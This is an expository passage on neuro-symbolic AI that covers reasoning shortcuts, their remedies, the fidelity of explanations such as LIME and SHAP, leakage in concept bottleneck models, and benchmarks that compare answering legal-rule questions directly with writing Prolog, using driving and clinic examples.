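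These counts show how many mappings produce the correct decisions. They are not probabilities, because training does not choose a mapping at random. The counts grow quickly, since a decision that follows from M combinations of concepts multiplies the count by M^M. With "green light" back in the vocabulary, six combinations lead to "stop" and two to "proceed", which allows 6^6 × 2^2 = 186,624 mappings.

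Suppose annotators now label only the pedestrians in every training image. With "green light" left out again, the network has only one acceptable description for "red light only", since the other two include a pedestrian. It has two each for "pedestrian only" and "both", because it can still get the light wrong when somebody is in the road. This leaves four possible mappings. Three are still shortcuts, but none of the four would make the ambulance drive at a pedestrian.

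A developer could instead give each concept its own part of the input, so that the "red light" output receives only the traffic signal and the "pedestrian" output only the road. Each output can then match the truth, invert it, always fire or never fire. With no red light and no pedestrian, neither output may fire, which rules out inverting and always firing. With a red light and no pedestrian, only the "red light" output can make the car stop, so it must fire, which rules out never firing. The same argument applies to "pedestrian", so only the intended mapping remains.

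This argument holds only if the training data includes scenes with one hazard at a time. If everyone in the training data crossed at a red light, a "pedestrian" output that never fired would fit every decision. The car would fail to stop for someone crossing anywhere else.

### Why more decisions do not help

If the rules give the same decision for two different combinations of concepts, correct decisions cannot determine which combination the network should have predicted, even with unlimited data. This is called non-identifiability. Marconato and colleagues review a theorem by Yang and colleagues showing that a system can have zero error on decisions while its error on concepts is arbitrarily large. Changing the architecture does not solve this. DeepProbLog, semantic loss, Logic Tensor Networks and abductive learning all allow the same deterministic shortcuts, because they derive the same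 decisions from the rules once the concepts are certain.

In the counting formula, shortcuts have four causes: the rules, the training data, the loss and the class of networks. Rules prevent shortcuts if every combination of concepts leads to a different decision, but the driving rule assigns "stop" to three combinations. Training data can allow shortcuts if it has too few examples. Suppose a network must learn to read handwritten digits from two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It can satisfy both by reading 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4. Two more examples, 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8, rule out every wrong reading. The loss matters because it may penalise only wrong decisions or other things as well. The class of networks determines which mappings the system can learn, for example when each output receives its own part of the image.

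Many shortcuts come from symmetry in the rules. For example, swapping the names "pedestrian" and "red light" leaves the driving rule unchanged. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) describes work that groups shortcuts that differ only by such a relabelling. A developer can try to break the symmetry by adding another rule, such as that a light is never red and green at once. A network that calls a pedestrian at a green light a "red light" then breaks the new rule, unless it also fails to report the green light. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) examines when a set of rules determines the intended mapping. One necessary condition is that swapping two concept values never turns one valid mapping into another. This condition is not sufficient, because a network can merge two concepts without swapping them.

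More shortcuts are possible when the system learns its rules as well as its concepts. It can then combine wrong concepts with wrong rules and still decide correctly. Concept labels fix only part of this problem, because a network can predict every concept well and still learn the wrong rule.

### Concept accuracy in experiments

In 2023, Marconato and colleagues first trained models to tell whether three bits contain an odd number of ones and to add two handwritten digits. The training data for both tasks contained every combination of concepts. For each design, they collected 30 models with nearly perfect decisions. Every model had learned a shortcut on the bits task. On the digits task, 97 per cent of the models had learned one with DeepProbLog, 83 per cent with semantic loss and 100 per cent with Logic Tensor Networks. No model learned a shortcut when the network processed each bit or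 digit separately.

Separate processing stopped working in the next task, where the training data contained only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, each with two even or two odd digits. A network can then swap even digits for odd ones and still get the sums right. For example, 12 is both 4 + 8 and 5 + 7. The table gives the same paper's F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and are high only if a system finds most instances of something and raises few false alarms.

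| Task and system | F1 for decisions | F1 for concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Even and odd pairs, DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 0.1 |
| Even and odd pairs, semantic loss | 99.3 | 0.2 |
| Even and odd pairs, Logic Tensor Networks | 98.1 | 0.3 |
| BDD-OIA driving, DeepProbLog | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| BDD-OIA driving, DeepProbLog with concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |

The three systems in the top rows scored worse on concepts than a network guessing digits at random would, because they had learned a consistent but wrong reading of the digits.

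BDD-OIA is closer to real use. The full task has 21 concepts and four actions: move forward, stop, turn left and turn right. DeepProbLog guaranteed that every prediction obeyed the safety rules, but it predicted concepts much less accurately than actions. For some actions, the network predicted the same concepts regardless of what the scene actually contained. A trace built from these concepts would show valid reasoning from a wrong description of the scene.

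*BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) reports a similar gap on BDD-OIA, with scores of 72 for decisions and 34 for concepts. In the paper's digit task, all the systems tested got at least 90 per cent of decisions right but only about 43 per cent of concepts. On combinations missing from the training data, their decision accuracy fell almost to zero.

### Remedies and what they cost

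Labelling the concepts is the most direct remedy. On BDD-OIA it raised the concept score by 21 points and lowered the decision score by 3. Its main drawback is the amount of annotation it can require. In the worst case, ruling out every shortcut requires labelling every combination of concepts, and 21 yes-or-no concepts have about two million combinations. Labelling only a few concepts may achieve little. In the task with even and odd pairs, labels for two digits left DeepProbLog's concept score at 0.1. The score reached 88 when the researchers added a penalty that pushes the network to use all its concepts about equally often. Labels and the penalty together took Logic Tensor Networks to 98.6 but semantic loss only to 41.5. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) likewise finds that the way designers connect the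 rules to the network strongly affects how well the network avoids shortcuts.

Developers can also train one network on several tasks that use the same concepts. The ambulance's rule is dangerous if it is introduced only after training, but including it during training helps. Suppose the network learns from ordinary and emergency decisions about the same kinds of scene, and a dispatcher's signal marks the emergency ones. The ordinary decisions show whether there is any hazard, and the emergency decisions show whether there is a pedestrian. Only four mappings fit both sets of decisions, the same four that remain after annotators label pedestrians. This method requires a second set of correct decisions, which must include scenes where the two rules disagree.

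Marconato and colleagues tested this remedy on a small set of digit pairs. With sums alone, semantic loss scored 99.5 on decisions and 0 on concepts. With sums and products together, it scored 100 and 99.8. The choice of tasks still needs checking, because adding products can leave some shortcuts in place. In the example with 4 + 5 and 3 + 2, products rule out reading 4 as 3 and 5 as 6, because 3 × 6 is 18, not 20. But a network that swaps 4 and 5 still gets both the sum and the product right, although Marconato and colleagues state in their overview that products remove every shortcut from this example.

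Reconstruction needs no extra labels. The developer adds a second network that must redraw the input from the predicted concepts and details of style such as handwriting. This penalises a system that gives different scenes the same description. In the driving case, the three kinds of scene with a hazard must then get three different descriptions, which allows 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 mappings. One of them swaps "pedestrian" and "red light". Someone who noticed the swap could correct it by exchanging the names, but renaming cannot separate concepts that the network has merged. Reconstruction alone left concept scores at or near zero in the task with even and odd pairs. It is also hard to apply to street scenes, where the system must first separate a pedestrian from the background.

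The table compares these remedies in the driving case, assuming that every kind of scene appears in training.

| Remedy | Mappings with perfect decisions | Mappings that would make the ambulance drive at a pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 15 |
| Reconstruction | 6 | 4 |
| Labels for pedestrians | 4 | 0 |
| Ordinary and emergency decisions together | 4 | 0 |
| Separate input for each concept | 1 | 0 |

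Prototypes reduce the number of labels needed. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) uses a network that maps each image to a point in an abstract space. A concept's prototype is the average of the points for a few labelled examples, and the closer a new image's point is to the prototype, the more probable the concept. If the squared distance is 1 to "pedestrian" and 3 to "no pedestrian", the probability of "pedestrian" is e^−1 / (e^−1 + e^−3), or 0.88. Training on the rules can still move the points, but the labelled examples keep each concept close to its intended meaning.

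With one labelled image per digit, prototypes raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 4 to 96 in the task with even and odd pairs. In a task with coloured shapes, the score rose from 25 to 94, but it reached only 65 when one concept had no labelled example and 42 when two had none. For BDD-OIA, the researchers annotated 126 images with all 21 concepts, but the score rose only from 8 to 16, with a spread between runs of about 15 points. The method's guarantee assumes that examples of a concept cluster together in the abstract space, which handwritten digits do far more readily than the reasons for turning left at a junction.

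If some shortcuts remain, a system can at least show which concepts are ambiguous. Ordinary systems do this badly. On BDD-OIA, DeepProbLog's average gap between confidence and accuracy on concepts was 0.84, on a scale where 0 is ideal. The BEARS method trains several concept extractors, rewarding each for correct decisions and for disagreeing with the others about concepts. One extractor might call every hazard a red light and another might call them all pedestrians. Averaging the two gives both concepts a probability of 0.5, while "green light", on which they agree, stays near certainty. BEARS reduced the overall gap on BDD-OIA to 0.58, and to 0.14 for the concepts behind moving forward and stopping. It shows annotators which concepts to label first, but does not correct the concepts itself. Training time grows with the number of extractors, and five to ten were enough in the experiments.

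A single standard extractor cannot express this doubt because it treats concepts as independent. Suppose there is exactly one hazard, and the training decisions leave open whether it is a red light or a pedestrian. An extractor that independently gives "red light" and "pedestrian" a probability of 0.5 each also gives an empty road a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Because the label is "stop", training penalises that 0.25 until the extractor becomes certain of at least one hazard. *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that avoids this by filling in concepts over several steps, each taking account of the concepts already filled in. Once the model has filled in "no red light", it can raise "pedestrian" to near certainty. This requires only one model, and the overview reports that it matches or improves on BEARS both in calibration and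 in concept accuracy on new kinds of data.

*Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) adds soft preferences about how concepts relate, such as the order of two digits. On digit addition, its method came close to ideal concepts in 9 of 10 runs, while four earlier methods never did. However, the network's own concept score was only 50, and rose to 92 after a further step applied the preferences. A trace from this system should therefore use the corrected concepts and record that step.

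### When a foundation model supplies the concepts

A developer can also get concepts from a foundation model, a large network already trained on very broad data. In *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (2026), a vision-language model is asked to identify features such as digits, colours or shapes in an image, and a symbolic program then applies the rules. Nobody trains the concepts on the final decisions, so there is no pressure to merge pedestrians with red lights. In the paper's experiments, this worked as well as or better than having the vision-language model do the whole task.

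Marconato and colleagues expect the broad training of foundation models to act partly like concept labels and partly like training on several tasks, because a model that matches captions to huge numbers of images has to separate colours and shapes. They also cite tests from 2025 in which foundation models failed to identify some basic visual concepts. Models have improved since, so those results may be out of date. Stein and colleagues found a related failure in language models that have to invent both the concepts and the program that uses them. These models can produce poorly grounded symbols and still reach accurate answers. It is still unclear whether foundation models have reasoning shortcuts in the strict sense, because the existing theory assumes fixed rules and a separate concept extractor.

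A system's concept vocabulary can also be poorly chosen. *Concept-RuleNet* (Sinha, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier systems drew their concepts only from the names of the task's labels. A language model given only the word "stop" might propose "stop sign" for a dataset that contains none. Concept-RuleNet instead takes candidate concepts from the training images. When the system makes a decision, a vision model estimates how strongly each concept is present, but that model is another network whose grounding needs testing. The system also uses its rules alongside the output of an ordinary neural network, so the rules may not account for the whole decision.

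### Concepts that people dispute

The same shortcuts can affect moral concepts. Suppose a clinic uses a neuro-symbolic system to decide whether to release a patient's record to an insurer. The system must refuse if the patient has not consented or if the release would harm her, and may release the record otherwise. This rule has the same form as the driving rule, so it also allows 27 mappings. A network trained on the clinic's past decisions could learn a "no consent" concept that also fires whenever a release would be harmful.

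The system might then refuse a patient who has clearly agreed and record "no consent" as the reason in its trace, when the clinic's rule actually overrode her consent to protect her. The difference matters morally because overriding a competent person's choice needs a justification that respecting it does not. It also affects how she can object. She could answer the false reason by producing the signed form, but to answer the real one she would have to argue that the risk is hers to take. If she persuaded the clinic to delete the harm condition, the system would still refuse because its "no consent" concept would still fire.

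Concept labels would help if annotators agreed on what consent is, but they may not. Suppose a patient ticked a box on a ten-page form after a receptionist told him that he would not see a doctor otherwise. Some annotators will count the tick as consent, and others will say that he had no real choice. The formula for counting shortcuts assumes that every case has one true set of concepts, which Marconato and colleagues note is true for digits and for BDD-OIA. Cases involving consent have no such set until somebody chooses a standard, so until then there is no single intended mapping against which to count shortcuts. Correct decisions still cannot determine what the concept means, because non-identifiability does not depend on the formula's assumption.

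If six of ten annotators see consent and the developer takes a majority vote, later traces will show consent but not that four annotators disagreed. If the developer trains on the split instead, a probability of 0.6 may mean either that the signature is hard to read, which calls for a better copy, or that people disagree about what consent requires, which calls for a decision about the standard. BEARS does not separate these cases, because its extractors disagree about which concepts fit the training data. If they all train on the majority's labels, they may all agree even where the annotators did not. With prototypes, annotators can supply clear examples of consent and refusal, but the network then settles disputed cases by distances in its abstract space, and nobody has given a moral reason for those distances.

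Labels can also be wrong. In many BDD-OIA images, annotators wrongly marked concepts needed for turning left as absent. Every version of DeepProbLog in the 2023 experiments, including those trained with concept labels, predicted that those concepts were absent.

It is better to divide consent into facts that annotators can judge more easily: whether the patient signed, whether anyone explained the purpose, and whether he could refuse without losing care. A written rule then states which of these facts consent requires. People can read and debate that rule, and the trace shows which condition failed. The drawback is that the system needs more concepts. If consent requires all three facts, the clinic has four yes-or-no concepts including harm, and 15 of their 16 combinations lead to refusal. Decision labels alone would then be consistent with 15^15 mappings, or about 4 × 10^17, so annotators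 would need to label each fact.

"Harm" is harder to divide, because people disagree about both which losses count and how serious they must be. If the insurer raises the patient's premium after reading her record, some annotators will call that harm and others a fair price. A written rule could at least state whether a higher premium counts, so a patient who disagrees knows what to challenge.

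## How closely an explanation matches the computation, and what that costs

The fidelity of an explanation is how closely it matches the computation that produced the decision. A system with well-grounded concepts and widely accepted rules can still give a low-fidelity explanation. Suppose the clinic's system refuses to send a patient's record to an insurer because the release would harm her, although she has consented. The system displays this explanation: "We release records only with consent. This patient has not consented. We therefore refuse." The explanation is simple, plausible to an outsider, and valid, because the conclusion follows from the premises. But its fidelity is low, because consent had nothing to do with the refusal.

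An explanation can also have high fidelity without giving an acceptable reason for the decision. If a software fault makes the system refuse every request on a Friday, "it refused because today is Friday" has high fidelity. An engineer needs that explanation, but no patient would accept it as a reason. A printout of every multiplication in the network would match the computation perfectly, but nobody could use it.

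Readers' reactions to an explanation are a poor test of how closely it matches the computation. *Neuro-Symbolic methods for Trustworthy AI* (Michel–Delétie and Sarker, 2024) cites research showing that explanations can make people rely too heavily on a system even when the explanations are not particularly useful. It also cites evidence that people working with an AI system can decide faster but less accurately when the system gives explanations.

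### Explanations built afterwards

DeepProbLog carries a network's probabilities through written rules, and the trace is part of that computation. The reader sees the same sum that the system calculates to give "stop" a probability of 0.92. A post-hoc explanation instead comes from a separate method that approximates a finished system. Developers like such methods because they work with almost any model, so they can keep the most accurate one.

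Two of the most influential are LIME and SHAP, which Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, describe. LIME explains one decision by making small changes to the input, running the system on each changed version, and fitting a simple linear formula to the results. Take a scene with both a red light and a pedestrian, and a system that stops for either. Removing one hazard, the other, or both gives four versions of the scene, and the system stops in three of them. If all four count equally, the best-fitting formula is:

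score = 0.25 + 0.5 × (red light) + 0.5 × (pedestrian)

Each hazard counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. The formula's four scores are 0.25, 0.75, 0.75 and 1.25, so a reader who treats any score above 0.5 as "stop" will match the system every time. But the formula suggests that two hazards make a stronger case for stopping than one, whereas the system never added anything up and followed a rule under which one hazard is enough to stop.

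SHAP uses ideas from cooperative game theory to divide the output among the inputs, much as in the bank's breakdown of a loan applicant's risk score. It adds the inputs in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the result. With the same two hazards, whichever is added first changes "proceed" to "stop", and the second changes nothing, so each gets 0.5. Each would also get 0.5 if the rule were to stop only when both hazards are present, because the first would then change nothing and the second would change the decision.

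Two rules with different consequences thus produce the same explanation of this scene. In the clinic, a patient might learn that "no consent" and "harm" each contributed half of the refusal. Signing the consent form will get the record released if the rule requires both conditions for a refusal, but not if either one is enough. She can't tell which rule applies, because she sees only her own SHAP values and would need those of other patients.

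Sawant and Krejčí also warn that both methods can mislead when inputs are strongly correlated, because the methods often treat inputs as independent. They further object that equally accurate models can produce quite different rankings of which inputs matter. This is a fault only if the reader wants to use the ranking to learn about the world. Two models can reach the same accuracy in different ways, and faithful explanations of them should then differ.

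Other post-hoc methods extract rules from a trained network, and a rule is closer to a reason than a list of weights is. Pedagogical methods, such as Trepan, learn the rules from the network's inputs and outputs alone, while decompositional methods derive them from its internal units. NeSyFOLD works on image classifiers that contain kernels, which are small filters that respond to visual patterns. The survey *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how NeSyFOLD records which kernels are on or off for each image, learns rules from those records, and then names the kernels. Fidelity can fall when the method reduces a graded response to on or off, and again when somebody chooses a name for a kernel.

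The survey adds that NeSyFOLD does not name exception predicates, the conditions that block a rule. An extracted rule might then be "release the record if the patient consents, unless exception 1 applies". Someone checking a moral decision would most want to know what exception 1 is.

Extracted rules can match a network exactly if there are enough of them. *NN2Rules* (2022) converts a whole network into a list of rules that always gives the same answer as the network. Keeping only some of the rules makes the list easier to read but lowers its fidelity. The first few rules account for most of the agreement, but the remaining rules may cover important decisions.

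### Measuring agreement

The usual measure of fidelity is the share of inputs on which the explanation and the system give the same output. *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks* (2011) already used the term in this sense, for how closely extracted rules match the network's classifications. With n inputs, a system f and an explanation g, the measure is:

fidelity = (1/n) Σ_i 1[g(x_i) = f(x_i)]

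The term in brackets equals 1 if the two outputs agree on input x_i, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the clinic tests an extracted rule, "release the record exactly when the patient has consented", on 1,000 past decisions. The rule agrees with the system on 970, so its fidelity is 97 per cent. In 20 of the 1,000 cases, the patient had consented but the system refused because the release would harm her. The rule omits this moral exception, so its fidelity is zero on those 20 cases and 99 per cent on the other 980. An auditor who drew 50 of the 1,000 decisions at random would have more than a one-in-three chance of seeing none of the 20.

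Average fidelity can also be high because one answer is common. If the system releases 900 of the 1,000 records, the explanation "it releases every record" has a fidelity of 90 per cent.

The clinic should therefore report fidelity separately for each exception. It could also build pairs of cases that differ in a single condition, such as whether the release would harm the patient, and check that the explanation's answer changes whenever the system's does. As the LIME formula shows, even perfect agreement wouldn't establish that the explanation and the system compute the answer in the same way. Establishing that requires intervening inside the system, such as by switching off the "harm" concept and seeing whether the refusal disappears.

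Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano (2026), in *Symbols and Neurons*, reviewed 273 studies that use symbols to explain or constrain deep networks. About 29 per cent extract symbolic knowledge after training, 26 per cent inject it during training, and 45 per cent build hybrid systems. Stan and colleagues found that evaluation methods varied widely and that few studies involved human participants. They recommend reporting fidelity alongside accuracy.

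### Whether readable decisions are less accurate

Many developers accept post-hoc explanations because they think that a readable system would perform worse. Their argument has three premises:

1. The most accurate predictor for a task uses some features that have no names.
2. A system that decides only through named concepts cannot use those features.
3. The unnamed features carry information about the right answer that the named concepts lack.

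It follows that the readable system is less accurate. People often leave out the third premise, but the argument needs it, because named concepts might carry the same information in another form.

According to Stan and colleagues, Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is a myth. Michel–Delétie and Sarker report that she also opposes post-hoc explanations because they can be misleading. They contrast her view with that of Gilpin and colleagues, who would keep such explanations but tell users clearly about their limits.

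Rudin's objection is most convincing for data in tables, where people have already named the columns. A bank's network receives "income" and "recent defaults", so a short set of rules over the same columns might do equally well, and the bank ought to try that before buying something opaque. *NN2Rules* strengthens the case, because an owner whose list of rules always agrees with the network can run the list and discard the network. A list that sometimes disagrees misdescribes some of the network's decisions.

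Images and language are harder. Pixels have no useful names, so someone must choose the concepts, and those concepts may leave out something that matters. For example, a patient's letter may show reluctance through its tone, which a system whose only concept is "signed the form" will miss.

For moral decisions, the way accuracy is measured also matters. If the clinic scores its system against past staff decisions, the unnamed features may include prejudice, such as a habit of releasing some patients' records more readily than others'. A system without those features would match the staff less often but treat patients better. The lost feature could also be a morally important fact that nobody thought to list, like the cyclist lying in the road whom the driving rule omits. One can't tell which from the fall in accuracy alone, so somebody has to read the cases that the readable system gets wrong.

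### Concept bottleneck models

Most measurements of this trade-off come from concept bottleneck models. The first part of the model predicts named concepts from the input, and the second part predicts the final answer from those concepts alone. The second part is usually a weighted sum learned in training, whereas people wrote the rule in the driving case. A hard model passes only a yes or no for each concept to the second part, while a soft model passes a graded score, such as 0.91 for "curved beak".

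*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) compared three hard and three soft models with an ordinary network on three image datasets. CUB contains photographs of 200 bird species, and the other two have labels for the parts of objects. The table shows the percentage of correct final answers.

| Dataset | Hard models | Soft models | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (birds) | 72–73 | 70–74 | 73 |
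| Pascal-Part | 52–70 | 80–83 | 89 |
| PartImageNet | 9–10 | 71–75 | 77 |

The CUB results seem to support Rudin, since naming the concepts barely reduced accuracy. The PartImageNet results are weaker evidence against her than they seem, because the dataset's vocabulary has only 40 concepts to separate 158 classes. Alshami and colleagues found that even a classifier given the true concepts labelled only about 12 per cent of images correctly. The hard models predicted 98 per cent of the concepts correctly, but the vocabulary was too small for them to tell the classes apart.

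That makes the soft models' results suspicious. They used the same 40 concepts but scored above 70 per cent, six times what the true concepts support, so the additional information must have come from the image in some other way.

### Leakage

Leakage occurs when a concept's score carries information that its name does not express. For example, suppose two patients have both consented to the release of their records, and neither release would cause harm. The network gives "consent" a score of 0.96 for one patient and 0.91 for the other, who has a costly illness. The second part of the model learned in training to release a record only if the consent score exceeds 0.93, so the system releases the first patient's record and withholds the other's. When the scores are rounded to words, both traces read "consent, no harm", and the illness appears in neither.

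Leakage differs from a reasoning shortcut, in which the concepts are wrong. Here "consent" is correct for both patients, so a test of concept accuracy would not detect the leakage. Leakage raises accuracy whenever the hidden information helps predict the answer, but it makes any explanation that relies on the concept's name less faithful. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example in which a model raises its score for the correct class, "male", by encoding the name of a basketball team in the concept "young".

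Alshami and colleagues measure leakage with a score called CTL, for concept-to-label leakage:

CTL_i = max(0, I(c_i, y)/H(y) − I(c*_i, y)/H(y))

Here y is the final answer, c_i is the model's prediction for concept i, and c*_i is the concept's true value. H(y) is the initial uncertainty about the answer, and I(c_i, y) is how much knowing c_i reduces it. If the answer is a person's sex and half the people in a set of photographs are men, H(y) is one bit. If youth is equally common among men and women, the true value of "young" gives no information about sex. A predicted "young" score that always differed between men and women would remove all the uncertainty, so its CTL would be 1.

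Hard models had almost no leakage by this measure, while soft models leaked on every dataset. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports average scores of 0.05 for a standard concept bottleneck model and 0.10 for a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single score. An energy-based design called ECBM scored only 0.002 because it predicts the answer from the image without using its concepts. A leakage score near zero is therefore reassuring only if the model uses its concepts to make the decision.

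*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* measures leakage differently. It ranks the concepts from least to most relevant to the answer, adds them one at a time, and records how much better the model's concept values predict the answer than the true values do. If concepts that should be irrelevant still predict the answer well, they are leaking. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) tested another measure on synthetic data and found that its stability depended on the classifier they used to estimate the information.

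### Where the accuracy on birds comes from

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, explain why using concepts did not seem to reduce accuracy on the bird photographs. They trained classifiers using only the concepts that human annotators had marked in each image. The best one identified 37.5 per cent of the birds, about half the accuracy of published concept models. This figure is a rough guide, not an upper limit, because a single crowd worker labelled each image and made mistakes, and a network may detect finer differences than a yes-or-no label records.

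The researchers then tested whether the concepts that a model displays are enough to reproduce its answers. A concept embedding model trained on the per-image labels identified 67.5 per cent of birds correctly. A simple classifier given only the model's displayed concept scores reached 52.2 per cent, and 38.8 per cent when the researchers rounded the scores to yes or no. The same kind of classifier reached 68.6 per cent when given the model's internal lists of numbers. About 15 points of the model's accuracy therefore depended on information missing from the displayed scores. For a standard concept bottleneck model, the equivalent gap was only one point.

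In another test, researchers blurred the part of the bird that a concept refers to. If the score for "red wing" depends on the wing, it should fall when the wing is blurred. In the concept embedding model, the average score fell by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, 0.017 more than when they blurred a random patch. Yet the predicted species changed in 19 per cent of cases, so the missing evidence affected the decision even though the concept scores offered as its explanation hardly changed.

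Saralajew and colleagues also limited each concept score to one small patch of the image. The accuracy of species predictions from these scores fell from 72 per cent with the whole image to 43 per cent, close to what the human annotations support. Concept accuracy fell much less, from 96 to 90 per cent. Most of the scores' extra information about species had come from the rest of the bird and its surroundings.

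The audit also weakens the evidence that hard models succeed on this dataset. The usual labels give every photograph of a species the same list of concepts, including those hidden by the bird's pose or a branch. A network can therefore recognise the species first and then fill in its typical concepts, without detecting whether the beak is curved. The resulting yes-or-no answers contain no more information about the species than the labels do, so a leakage score of zero does not rule this out.

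Some researchers defend leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes leaked information about the answer from leaked information about other concepts. It also covers bypasses, which are connections that carry unnamed features from the image directly to the final part of the model. Saralajew and colleagues accept that some leakage can be benign when the vocabulary is incomplete, provided someone finds out where the extra accuracy comes from.

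Letting a model use unnamed information seems reasonable for identifying birds. In a decision about a patient, that information could be her illness or her ethnicity, so allowing it would defeat the purpose of the trace. A developer who needs the accuracy has two better options. They can find the missing feature, name it, and let people argue about whether the system may use it. Or they can confine all unnamed information to an explicit bypass and record, for each decision, whether the answer would have been different without it.

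Written rules leave less room for leakage but don't eliminate it. A fixed rule layer cannot learn that a consent score of 0.91 means something different from 0.96, but training can still adapt the extractor to the rule. Suppose the training data contains scenes in which the car stopped for a fallen cyclist, and the vocabulary has no concept for a fallen cyclist. Training will then raise the score for "pedestrian" or "red light" in those scenes, so the car will stop correctly but its trace will show the wrong reason.

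### Answering in language or through a program

A language model can answer a question about rules directly, or it can translate the rules and facts into a program for a solver to run. In the second case, the trace of the run shows exactly how the solver derived the answer from the program, even if the model mistranslated a rule.

*DEONTICBENCH* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches. The benchmark contains 6,232 tasks on US federal tax, airline baggage fees, immigration appeals and state housing law. Each task supplies the relevant rules, the facts of a case and a question. The models answered in three ways: directly, by writing a program in Prolog (a logic programming language), and by writing one after seeing worked examples. The table shows some results on the hardest tasks. Fees and tax amounts count as correct if within a dollar of the right answer. The other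 rows give F1 scores averaged over the two possible answers.

| Task and model | Direct answer | Prolog, no examples | Prolog, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline fees, o3 | 37.8 | 18.5 | 90.8 |
| Airline fees, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.2 | 5.7 | 85.8 |
| Tax amounts, o3 | 33.5 | 44.4 | 15.2 |
| Tax amounts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41.2 | 21.9 | 21.6 |
| Housing law, GPT-5.1 | 18.4 | 41.2 | 46.8 |
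| Immigration appeals, GPT-5.1 | 71.5 | 65.9 | 61.4 |

The most striking result, o3's rise from 37.8 to 90.8 on airline fees, cannot be attributed to Prolog alone. The higher score used Prolog with worked examples, while the direct answers were given without any. Without examples, Prolog did worse than answering directly. A fair test would also have given examples to the models that answered directly.

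The method of choosing the hard tasks biases the comparison in the other direction, against Prolog. Dou and colleagues had o3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 write Prolog for every problem, and treated a problem as potentially hard if at least one attempt failed. Human reviewers then removed the ambiguous ones. The researchers did not also select problems by whether direct answers failed. The hard set is also small, with only 35 tasks on tax amounts. Claude's score of 41.2 per cent has a 95 per cent interval from about 26 to 57, which overlaps with the interval for its Prolog score.

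The two approaches also fail differently. Dou and colleagues count an abstention when a program will not run or when they cannot extract an answer from the output. Models abstained more often with Prolog and gave more wrong answers when answering directly. The scores count both as errors, but in a clinic a confident wrong answer is worse because, unlike a crash, it doesn't alert anyone that the case needs a person. Even so, a large share of the failures with Prolog were programs that ran without error and returned the wrong result.

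### Newer scores

Later experiments in *DAR* (Dou, Jurayj and colleagues, June 2026) let models search the statute as a file and run Python for the arithmetic. On the hard tax amounts, GPT-5.2's score rose from 30 to 60 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 36 to 54. Smaller open models tended to get worse. Qwen3.5-35B, for example, fell from 34 to 11 per cent. The largest open model in the family, Qwen3.5-397B, reached 77 per cent on tax, the best result, but fell from 19 per cent to zero on airline fees.

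Scores from the two papers are not comparable. When answering directly, GPT-5.1 got 28 per cent of the hard airline questions right in the first paper and 86 per cent in the second. The later method gives a weaker trace, because its search log records which passages the model read but not how it got from them to the answer.

*Imprompt* (2026) tested a mixture of program and language on 276 tax cases, taking the majority answer of three models. Accuracy was 52.9 per cent for direct answers, 54.3 per cent for an ordinary program, and 59.1 per cent for a version that worked step by step. *From Statute to Control Flow* (2026) gave models a tree showing a statute's structure. The overall gains were mixed, and the tree was most informative in cases where an exception decided the outcome. Averaging obscures the results in those cases, so a small overall gain may understate the value of explicit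 structure for moral decisions.

By the summer of 2026, language models still could not reliably find and reason with rules. In *RuleWeaver* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest for reasoning on cases that combined rules from different sources, at about 50, and found 62.5 per cent of the relevant rules. Laboratories have since released stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos 5.2, so these figures may understate what AI can now do.

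The kind of problem may be a more lasting guide to whether a solver helps than any particular score. He and Wang (2025), in *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?*, compared GPT-4o's written reasoning with programs it wrote for a solver. On logic puzzles that require trying many combinations and backing out of dead ends, the solver raised accuracy from 28 to 72 per cent. On school arithmetic problems, GPT-4o got 95 per cent right by reasoning in words and 88 per cent with the better of two solvers when it had no example program to follow. On everyday science questions, using Prolog reduced its accuracy from 82 to 27 per cent, largely because the programs left out facts that a reader takes for granted.

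Most of the moral cases discussed so far have a short chain of inference and many unstated facts. According to He and Wang's findings, a solver will seldom make such decisions more accurate, so the reason to use one is the trace it produces. The exceptions are problems where the search itself is hard, such as assigning scarce hospital beds under several fairness rules at once.

### The cost of computing a trace

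Exact reasoning with probabilities can take a lot of computation, because a predictor like DeepProbLog has to account for every combination of concepts, about two million in the full driving dataset. This kind of calculation is #P-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems of counting the solutions to a logical formula, and no known method is fast for every set of rules.

Knowledge compilation, the step in which DeepProbLog turns its rules into a diagram, reduces the computation needed in many cases. If the rule is to stop for any of 21 hazards, the diagram tests each hazard in turn and ends at "stop" at the first one present. The system then needs 21 steps per image instead of two million, and engineers can reuse the diagram for each new image because only the probabilities change. Some rules, however, have conditions that interact in so many ways that the diagram becomes very large.

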